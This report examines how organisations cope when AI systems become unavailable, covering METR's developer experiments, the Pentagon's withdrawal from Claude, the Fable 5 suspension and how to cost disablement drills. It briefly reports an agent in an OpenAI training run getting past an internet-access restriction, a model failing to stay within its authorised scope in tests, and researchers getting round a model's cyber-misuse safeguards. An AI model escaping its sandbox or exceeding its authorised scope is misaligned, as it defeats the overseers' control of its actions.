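People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did worse on a test of what they had learned. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison, but the trial covered only one short task, so it is unclear whether the gap would close after months of work.

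### Developers who refuse to work without AI

An experiment on losing AI needs people who are willing to give it up, and METR has had trouble finding them. Its first study used data from February to June 2025. Experienced developers (16, according to Fortune) worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%).

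METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of those developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that removing AI would have shortened the original group's tasks by about 16% in early 2025 but lengthened the returning developers' tasks by about 22% later that year.

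METR treats the new figures with caution. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

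That habit can hide nearly all of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has six tasks that take five hours each, with or without AI, and four that each take two hours with AI and 20 without. Doing all ten takes 38 hours with AI and 110 without. If the developer submits only the first six, the experiment will show no effect from AI.

Developers who are reluctant to work without AI may still be able to do so. Some may also have declined to take part because METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR is considering changes including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and the same fixed tasks for everyone. It could also have each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. That would prevent people from holding back individual tasks, but it would probably put off even more of those who rely on AI most.

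An employer has more control than METR because it can choose who works without AI and which tasks they get. But claims handlers can still put off difficult claims until the drill is over. The insurer could measure their reluctance by offering a randomly set bonus for each day worked without the model. If half the handlers accept 20 euros in January but it takes 60 euros to persuade half of them in July, working without AI has become more unpleasant, even if they can still do it.

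### Using the evidence in one organisation

In each study, people adapted quickly when they lost AI. Italians looked for VPNs on the first working day, and the South Korean volunteers postponed tasks or lowered their standards.

The studies disagree most about beginners. In Italy, newer programmers did better without ChatGPT according to one paper and worse according to another. In Norway, inexperienced doctors gained the most from AI, and their detection rate stayed above its original level after they lost access to AI. The results may differ because AI helped in some of these jobs and hindered in others. A deployer can't use an estimate from a study of a different job or a much older model.

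The insurer can collect its own evidence whenever its AI provider has an outage. It could compare each handler's output during the outage with the same hours in earlier weeks, then subtract any change in a team that doesn't use the model. To separate the loss of the model's help from a decline in handlers' own skills, it also needs to know how many claims each handler could settle before the model arrived. Old records may contain that figure for long-serving staff, but it doesn't exist for people who joined later. The insurer could train a few new handlers without the model for their first six months, then compare their unaided work with that of colleagues who had the model from the start.

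## Withdrawals by order: the Pentagon, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's pauses

Experiments and outages show what individuals lose when AI becomes unavailable. An order for a whole organisation to stop using an AI system also shows whether the organisation can do so, and how quickly. The best-documented case is probably the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which took more than seven months in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

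### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

Claude became available on the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024. In February 2026 it was still the only AI model available there, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Much of its use was through Maven Smart System, defence technology company Palantir's platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

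Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says its leaders grasped how much they relied on Claude only after a raid on Venezuela in January. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael recalls warning Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department depended on one supplier "without another alternative". He said this a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, when he had reason to make the company look dangerous. But Axios had already reported that Claude had no approved rival on the classified systems. A dependency register with a field for alternative suppliers would have shown that there were none, without a dispute to reveal it.

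### The order, the deadline and the exemptions

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After they failed to agree, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology and announced a six-month phase-out. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that Hegseth then said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The US government normally reserves that label for companies from hostile countries.

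Sources give different dates for the formal designation. Air Force Times, which carried a Reuters report, gives 3 March. Janes reports that Anthropic received the Pentagon's letter on 4 March, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement from 5 March that made the designation effective immediately. The deadline ran from the February order, so it expired in late August.

The Pentagon also told contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. In effect, it asked for a dependency register after deciding to stop using them. The Financial Express article *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* says contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected most of them to find this very hard because they would have to vouch for their entire supply chain. The hypothetical insurer would have the same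 trouble with vendor V, which doesn't disclose that its fraud checker calls provider P.

An internal memo signed by Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, let units apply to keep using Claude after the deadline in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The use had to be critical to a national security operation and have no viable alternative, and the unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The memo prioritised removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence.

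The memo's condition for an exemption is close to Shelby's definition of an irreducible dependency, so exemptions were available for the uses that were hardest to give up. The Pentagon both gave the order and, as the deployer, had to obey it, yet it still needed a way to make exceptions. An outside regulator would find exceptions harder to refuse because it knows less about a firm's work. Turner predicted "a flurry of waiver requests". If the Pentagon published how many units applied and how many succeeded, outsiders could begin to judge how deep the dependency was.

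### Swapping the model and rebuilding the rest

To replace Claude, the Pentagon had plenty of work to do around the model, and the insurer's table of switching costs lists only work of that kind. The exchange itself may well be as easy as a source close to Palantir suggested in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in March: "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." The magazine says it takes minutes.

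Air Force Times reports that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose the AI agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Any replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network.

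Users also had habits to unlearn. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, pointed out that people who had used Claude for months knew its typical mistakes. They might keep checking for those while the new model made different ones. A test on past cases wouldn't reveal this problem, because it grades the model's answers and not how well people check them.

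Kahn also described Claude as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent that acts by itself, which should have made the exit easier. An organisation whose agents carry out whole tasks would probably have more to rebuild.

An official said that Pentagon staff were now doing some of Claude's work, such as querying large datasets, by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel. This is rare evidence that a manual fallback existed, but the official gave no figures for speed or accuracy. Several of the people who described the exit as painful also preferred Claude, and one called it "the best", so they had a reason to exaggerate how disruptive losing it was.

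### Forecasts and the outcome

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By September, Michael reported that most of the move was over, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). These statements can be compared with each other and with the other estimates, which is possible for few exits.

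| Who | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth | 27 February | Out within six months |
| Source close to Palantir | March | Models are simple to swap |
| Stanley | March | More than a month before the transition starts |
| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | March | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement for an existing system |
| Michael | 10 September | About 90% moved, the rest by the end of the month |

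On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement came 220 days after the order and 39 days after the deadline. MyJoyOnline carries the full BBC report under the title *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

Hegseth's limit was therefore too short by about a fifth, while Saunders' lower figure was nearly five months longer than the whole exit took. Saunders may have been thinking of the normal approval process, and the Pentagon had good reason to hurry. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI also announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, so one replacement was available early. Still, well-informed people's initial estimates ranged from "simple" to a year and a half. The insurer's managers would probably disagree just as widely about provider P until somebody tried to leave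 it.

It isn't certain when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But one person told the BBC that Pentagon employees had used Claude throughout the dispute, and several said it was still in use the week before Michael's statement. Several also described its use in intelligence work, including through Maven. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had changed the main system while some units kept older workflows. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to report success. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, several of them anonymous, and some may have been describing what they saw months earlier.

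MeriTalk obtained the same statement from a department spokesperson. That confirms what the Pentagon claims, but not that every program has stopped calling Claude. Logs from the department's networks could show whether any still do, if they covered every route to the model. Michael's figure of 90% is also unclear, because he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. Organisations usually move their easy cases first, so the last tenth of the systems may take much more than a tenth of the effort.

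### Waiting for a reversal

Some of the delay was deliberate. One Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between switching quickly to a rival and leaving Claude in a way that would let them return.

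There was some reason to bet that the order would lapse. A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to the wider government restrictions, and an appeals court in Washington did not uphold the supply-chain designation until 25 September, by two votes to one. A late exit therefore doesn't by itself show that the Pentagon was unable to leave sooner. Some staff may have been unable to do without Claude during a war, but others may have preferred it or been waiting for the order to lapse.

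Other organisations left faster, or said they would. Capital Brief reported that some defence technology companies dropped Claude soon after the blacklisting. A Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. He didn't say how much they had relied on it before, so they may have left quickly because they had little to replace.

Customers of Cursor, a popular AI programming tool, faced a similar choice later in the year. SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for.

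OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without giving a new end date, according to *OpenAI fait volte-face* on the French technology site Clubic. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the deal strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and Clubic says OpenAI hasn't explained its change of mind.

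In hindsight, a developer who spent the autumn moving to another model did not need to. The episode is weak evidence of whether Cursor's users could have coped without OpenAI's models, partly because they could have kept using them in the tool by paying OpenAI directly through their own accounts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). A dependency graph with separate nodes for the provider and each account would show that route.

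The insurer can work out when waiting makes financial sense. Let *S* be the switching cost, *L* the extra cost if the cut-off finds it unprepared, and *r* the chance that the provider or the authority changes its mind. The expected costs are

- preparing now: *S*
- waiting: (1 − *r*) × (*S* + *L*)

Waiting is cheaper if *r*, the chance of a reversal, is greater than *L* ÷ (*S* + *L*). The insurer's switching cost, *S*, is 600,000 euros. If the insurer starts work only when P cuts it off, the move takes 60 working days and leaves a backlog of 30,000 claims. Temporary handlers would settle those claims for 450,000 euros, which is *L*. A manager who thinks the chance of a reversal is above 43% will therefore wait.

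That calculation ignores the customers behind those 30,000 claims, who would wait weeks or months for their money. It also means that every order an authority withdraws makes the next one less effective, because deployers raise their estimate of *r*. A regulator could lower that estimate again by requiring a deployer to rehearse the exit during a dispute. The insurer would have needed to start promptly in any case, because its exit test took 84 calendar days. With Cursor's notice period, it would have lost access eight days before it was ready.

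### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5, then its newest general model, without notice. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

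Bove (2026) confirms the models' return in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By Anthropic's dates, the suspension lasted nearly 19 days, somewhat longer than the two weeks in the headline.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could do everything the method exposed. Whoever was right, a safety regulator might have to act on this kind of event, in which someone finds a weakness and an authority wants the model withdrawn the same day.

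The documented effects on customers are slight. Anthropic thanked its users for their patience during "this disruption" but didn't describe any losses. Two law firms wrote about the suspension while it was in force. Both sell advice on this kind of risk, and both discussed what might happen to a dependent company, but neither named one that had suffered. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) warned that the risk was no longer theoretical for firms with Fable 5 in their core workflows and no fallback.

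The suspension was likely to do little damage because customers had had the model for only three days, too short a time to retrain staff or dismantle an old process. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, so a company that had been using Opus 4.8 on 8 June could in most cases go back to it. The suspension therefore mainly tested how fast customers could change a setting.

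Even that could go wrong, because some software adopts a provider's latest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check the model names, routing rules and fallback settings in their systems. If the insurer's mail-sorting program always requested the newest model, it would have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone deciding to depend on it. The government's letter arrived on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, 11:21 p.m. in Paris. If the program had no backup model, the handlers would have found the post unsorted on Monday morning. An engineer could have fixed this in minutes, but might still have needed approval to send customers' data to a different model.

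When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a stricter filter. It blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine programming. The software sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. A programming team that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would therefore have had to test it again in July.

The Pentagon had six months to stop using a model it had built its work around. Fable 5's customers had to stop immediately, but they barely used the model. Neither case shows what would happen if a company lost a deeply embedded model overnight, had no close substitute, and had to fall back on manual work.

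### When the laboratory depends on its own model

AI laboratories are deployers too, since their engineers use the models they build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Anthropic measured this itself, and it sells Claude as a programming tool.

The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes doesn't determine how much output Anthropic would lose without it, so the loss need not be four fifths. Suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a month without AI and merges 250,000 with it, of which the model writes 200,000, or 80%. If the team lost the model and returned to its old pace, its output would fall by 60%. If the team merged only 100,000 lines with AI as well, the model might still write 80% of them, but without it the team would have to work extra hours and might lose no output. To find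 out which case is closer to its own, Anthropic would have to measure how much its engineers now produce without Claude.

In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work with its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security controls. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any inference (running a model to get answers) in which they use tools. Coding agents need tools to open files and run programs.

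The September pause comes closest to a disablement drill, because it could take coding agents away from engineers who use them daily. But it covered only the most capable models. If OpenAI's engineers could still use older ones, they replaced one model with another, much as Fable 5's customers could by switching to Opus 4.8.

OpenAI does not appear to have published what the pauses cost. The length of a pause is a poor measure of the cost, because engineers may have spent the two weeks on other work that needed doing anyway. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, so the lost sales are a cost of that fault, not of working without AI.

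A laboratory's dependence on its own model could matter more for safety than an insurer's, because it may slow the work needed to end a pause safely. Suppose engineers switch off their best model until they have built a better safeguard, but they normally use that model to write and check their code. The safeguard will then take longer to build, and managers will feel more pressure to end the pause early. Before any pause, a laboratory could estimate this delay by having one team build a small safeguard without the model while another builds the same safeguard with it.

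### The missing "before"

The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude, but outsiders have no figures for how well the work went before, during or after the switch. Michael said in September that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. In March, an IT contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models may have improved in between, or each man may have repeated what he heard from people who agreed with him.

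One official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or use the AI inside an email inbox, and the government system was a new, unclassified platform. The twelvefold gap may have been just as large before the order, so it may not reflect the loss of Claude.

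An organisation ordered to withdraw an AI system can collect better evidence with little extra effort. The insurer could spend the first two weeks of its notice period recording how many claims each handler settles and how many contain errors. During the exit, it could list every task that staff postpone, drop or do by hand, and log every exemption request with the reason. It could then compare a manager's statement that health claims "cannot" move to another model with the result of trying to move them.

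If departments stop using the model at different times, the insurer can also compare those that have stopped with those that still use it, as the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban compared countries. The comparison would mislead if the first department to stop is the one that needed the model least, but the insurer can avoid that by choosing the order at random. The Pentagon moved its systems at different times over seven months, so its records may be enough to attempt such a comparison.

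## Practical obstacles to testing

Some Pentagon staff who were ordered to replace Claude put it off because they liked Claude or expected the order to lapse. People have similar reasons to put off an exit test or a disablement drill, which costs money and delays customers now but is useful only if the organisation later has to leave its AI system.

### The person who pays gains little

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's head of claims has to pay for a drill from her own budget. It costs 15,500 euros, and her department falls behind for a week. If provider P never fails while she holds the job, she gets nothing back. If the drill goes badly, she has to ask the board for more handlers and explain why she didn't ask earlier, whereas without a drill she can truthfully say that she knows of no problem.

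The law can give managers another reason to avoid testing. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of one article of the EU's AI Act, covers deployers of "high-risk" AI, a legal category that includes uses such as hiring and credit assessment. A deployer with reason to think that such a system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A reliance drill might give the deployer that reason if handlers approved most of the errors an investigator had planted.

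The board can remove part of the problem by paying for tests from a central budget and setting the dates a year ahead, so that no manager has to volunteer. It can also decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. For example, the insurer could commit to hiring two handlers whenever output without the model falls below 15 claims a day, so that nobody has to argue for the money afterwards.

Hunter and colleagues also expect some outside pressure. Companies that insure against AI accidents may charge less to organisations that manage risk well, and business partners may ask for proof that staff catch AI errors. Hunter and colleagues give no example of a drill that lowered a premium.

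An independent tester makes a bad result harder to hide. Such testers already exist for phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. Large companies often run these in-house, while smaller ones hire specialists to send the emails and write a report. But a specialist who wants to be hired again has a reason to set an easy test, so the board, rather than the head of claims, should choose the tester and receive the report.

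Hungary has made exercises a legal duty for organisations that provide essential services. Horváth and Hábermayer (2026), both officers in the disaster management service that enforces the rules, explain them in *A kockázat alapú gondolkodás gyakorlati elemei a kritikus szervezeteknél III. rész*. From 2026, each organisation must hold at least one exercise a year, which its own resilience manager assesses. The authority also selects some organisations for a "complex" exercise, which it grades on the spot as a pass or a fail. An organisation that fails must repeat the exercise by a set deadline, and the authority can fine it if it skips the repeat or fails again. The threat of a fine gives managers a reason to prepare, but also to prefer an undemanding scenario. The first exercises are due this year, so it is too early to say which effect is stronger.

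### Customers who never agreed to a test

If all the insurer's handlers worked without the model for a day at the drill's average rate, 600 customers would wait longer for their money without having agreed to it. The insurer can argue that the same customers would fare worse if it ever lost the AI without having rehearsed. That may justify a short delay, but not wrongly refusing someone's hospital bill. During a drill, a second handler should therefore check every refusal before the letter goes out.

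A smaller drill is safer, but it helps less than it seems to. Five handlers working without the model for five days delay the same 600 claims, because both versions take 25 days of handlers' time. The smaller drill delays only 120 claims a day, though, and the other 20 handlers can take the urgent ones. It also gives people time to get back into practice. In a one-day drill, each handler would work at the first-day rate of 11 claims, and 725 claims would be late.

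Hungary's rules let an organisation restrict its essential service during an exercise only proportionately and only for as long as necessary, but set no numerical limit on the harm. Hunter and colleagues give more practical guidance on when to avoid a live test. They advise investigators to be less confident of stopping a drill in time when staff work under time pressure or when decisions are open-ended, irreversible or backed by few safeguards. A live test is riskier for a hospital, which can't always correct a wrong dose, than for the insurer, which can correct a wrong payment the next week.

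Some drills can be moved to a training environment, such as those for military operators who use AI to watch for threats. One suggestion is to make these drills long, because operators in a real post have to stay alert for hours. An insurer could similarly have claims handlers settle old claims without the model. This would measure speed and accuracy without delaying anyone, but it would leave out calls from customers asking about their payments.

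### When there is nothing to go back to

The payments firm described earlier scrapped its rules engine when it adopted a machine-learning model. It can't hold a live drill, because switching the model off would leave payments unscreened.

A payments firm can test a fallback for its AI fraud detector on past data, without putting live payments at risk. Suppose the firm handles 200,000 payments a day, and an engineer writes a basic set of rules that flags 1% of them. Running the rules on last month's payments would produce 2,000 alerts a day. If the firm's staff can check 500 a day, it needs four times as many people or better rules. This test won't show how criminals would adapt once they noticed the simpler rules.

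An organisation that still has its manual process can pay to keep staff practised in it. If the insurer had one handler work permanently without the model, that handler would settle 20 fewer claims a day, which would cost 75,000 euros a year in temporary staff. Having all 25 handlers work without it for one morning a month would cost 54,000 euros a year. The second option is cheaper, and the skill doesn't disappear when one person resigns.

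### Secret help and advance warning

One handler who secretly uses a chatbot on a phone can distort the result of a drill. If four handlers settle 12 claims each and the fifth, with the chatbot's help, settles 32, the average is 16. The insurer should look at each handler's output as well as the average, and ask about any figure close to what handlers settle with the model.

People may admit to using other tools if they have nothing to lose by it. Developers in METR's study told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The insurer could promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer, and then add any tool they name to its dependency register. Using the chatbot spoils a test of a ban on all AI, because handlers couldn't use it under a real ban. It doesn't spoil a test of an outage at P, because handlers really could turn to another company's AI then, although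 they might breach customers' privacy by doing so.

It is harder to keep staff from knowing that they are being tested. Researchers who study phishing can hide a test among ordinary emails. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a simulation that ran through 2024 and used more than 13,000 fake emails. No employee received more than ten of them or the same template twice, and the researchers planned the rounds so that colleagues were less likely to warn each other. A reliance drill can copy this design. In a disablement drill, handlers notice within minutes that the model is off, so the insurer can only keep the date secret beforehand.

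Hungary's rules require both the people responsible for the risk, such as a machine operator, and those who would respond to the emergency to take part in planning the exercise. Horváth and Hábermayer also advise opening with a briefing on the tasks, locations and safety rules. The briefing makes accidents less likely, but it leaves participants better prepared than they would be in a real emergency.

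The insurer could measure the effect of a warning by telling only half the handlers the date of the drill. But if output varies between handlers from 12 to 20 claims, as in the earlier example, it would need about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two claims a day, and it has only 25 handlers in total. A simpler method is to compare the first day of a drill with the next real outage of similar length, which comes without warning. If handlers settle 11 claims on the first day of a drill and 8 in the outage, the insurer should base its plans on the 8.

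### Do repeated exercises become routine?

The evidence from phishing suggests that the training around a test matters at least as much as the test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 field experiment by Jensen, Dinger and colleagues with 355 university students and staff. Ten days after training, a fake email asked them for their university passwords. People who had received mindfulness training, which covers how they pay attention, were less susceptible than those who had received further training in rules and those who had received none. Including graphics in the material made no significant difference. One test after ten days can't show whether the benefit lasts, or whether more fake emails would have added to it.

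Phishing researchers can also repeat their tests far more often than the insurer can. A 12-month study by Abbasi and colleagues, listed in the same paper, recorded 49,373 interactions by 1,278 employees, or about 39 each. The insurer's handlers take part in a drill only once in 15 months, so forgetting is a bigger risk for them than boredom.

The people who organise the drill are more likely to fall into a routine. Horváth and Hábermayer warn against treating an exercise as a formality. They object to scenarios that are too easy, such as starting a backup generator at the press of a button, or absurd, such as an aircraft crashing on the site in a storm just as a lorry of dangerous goods explodes at the gate. They also warn organisations against using outside helpers' work to impress the authority. At the insurer, the easy version would be to switch the model off, check that the claims software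 still opens, and switch the model on again.

One recommendation is to make exercises harder over time. An organisation would first do the tasks one after another, and later all at once, as a real emergency would require. An insurer, for example, might start with car claims and add letters and the telephone queue in later drills.

Repeating the same drill can be useful training, but it makes the drill a worse test. Suppose first-day output on car claims rises from 11 to 13 and then 15 over three drills. Handlers may be better prepared for any loss of the model, or they may have got used to car claims in drills. Switching to health claims without notice would help to tell these apart. If output on health claims is still 10, the practice has helped only with car claims.

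### Models that change after the test

The insurer can keep an exit test up to date by rerunning its 2,000 test claims whenever provider Q changes its model, but handlers have to grade the new answers. At 40 answers a day per handler, the grading takes 50 days of handlers' time and costs 10,000 euros, or 40,000 euros a year if Q changes its model four times.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because the insurer already knows which of the old answers were right. Software can find the claims where the new version gives a different decision or amount. If 10% differ, handlers have 200 answers to grade, which costs 1,000 euros. Running a small sample every night would also reveal some changes that Q hadn't announced. An unchanged model can answer the same claim differently on two occasions, so the insurer first needs to know how much the answers normally vary.

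The contract can require Q to give notice and keep the old version running until the insurer has finished its checks. It could also require vendor V, which hides its use of P, to join a yearly exercise in which V's engineers cut their own connection to P. Hungary's complex exercises are a partial precedent, since they must test cooperation with at least one authority or partner, such as a supplier.

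The results of a disablement drill remain useful when the model changes, because the drill measures what people can do without a model. They go out of date as experienced handlers leave and new ones arrive who have never worked without one.

### Which laws require an off switch?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to test the button or to show that the work can continue afterwards, even though a claims model can halt safely and still leave a backlog of unanswered letters.

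These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that both dates apply to the sections containing Articles 14 and 26. The National Law Review reports that the Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days before then postponed them. The insurer would also have to establish whether its claims model counts as high-risk.

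The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under item MANAGE 2.4, quoted in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, organisations should have mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that don't perform as intended. Under another item, they should consider workable alternatives without AI. The accompanying Playbook, in an unofficial copy on myctrl.tools, includes a suggestion to regularly review the procedures for bypassing an AI system, including plans for backup systems. An organisation could do this review on paper, without testing the procedures. NIST describes the Playbook's suggestions as voluntary and is updating the framework.

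Montana came close to requiring a drill. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a policy, including a fallback, for continuing to operate without the AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the governor signed the bill. The enacted text, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the deployer can write after putting the system into use.

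| Rule | Ability to stop the AI | Test of that ability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required by design | Not in this article | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Duty to suspend use if there is a risk | Not in this article | Same dates |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Regular review suggested | Voluntary |
| Montana bill as introduced | Required | Required, including work without AI | Not enacted in this form |
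| Montana law as enacted | Not required | Not required | Signed in April 2025 |
| Hungary's exercise rules | Not specific to AI | Yearly exercise of the resilience plan | First exercises in 2026 |

Only the original Montana bill combined an off switch with a test of working without AI. DORA requires financial firms to test their exit plans, but a firm can comply by preparing to move to another supplier. Hungary's rules could cover AI without amendment. The yearly exercise they require must address at least one of the organisation's most significant risks and should expose its dependence on other organisations' services. An organisation that lists the loss of its AI provider in its resilience plan could therefore use that loss as its scenario.

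### What a one-day drill has to find

Without such a duty, the insurer has to decide whether a drill is worth the cost. A one-day drill for the whole claims department would delay 600 claims at the average rate and cost 15,500 euros, the same as the five-day drill. If ten temporary handlers cleared the claims over three days, customers would wait an average of two extra working days, a total of 1,200 days. At an invented price of 5 euros per customer per day, the delay would add 6,000 euros to the cost.

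The drill earns this back only if it reveals a fault that the insurer can fix before a real loss of the model. It is worth the cost if

*q* × *N* × *v* > *C*

where *q* is the chance of losing the model while the fix is still useful, *N* is the number of claims the fix would then keep from being late, *v* is the cost of one late claim and *C* is the cost of the drill.

Suppose *q* is 10% and the insurer would need 60 working days to move to Q, as in its exit test. A late claim costs the insurer 15 euros in temporary staff. If the backlog has to wait until Q's model is running, each claim is also about 30 days late on average, which costs the customer 150 euros.

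| Costs counted | Cost of the drill (euros) | Cost of a late claim (euros) | Claims the fix must save | Claims per handler per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's only | 15,500 | 15 | 10,333 | 6.9 |
| The insurer's and its customers' | 21,500 | 165 | 1,303 | 0.9 |

The insurer's first drill showed that each handler could settle about one more claim a day if team H had time to sort the letters. Over 60 days, that would mean 1,500 more claims settled, enough to justify the drill if customers' waiting time counts, but far too few otherwise. If the board cares about customers, it would therefore be right to overrule a head of claims who refused the drill, even though refusing would make sense for her own budget.

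The result depends heavily on *q*, the chance of losing the model, which nobody knows well. If *q* is 2% instead of 10%, the fix has to save more than four claims per handler per day, even when customers' waiting time is counted. Finding out that team H is too busy to sort letters would no longer be enough, but finding out that the off switch stops all payments might be.
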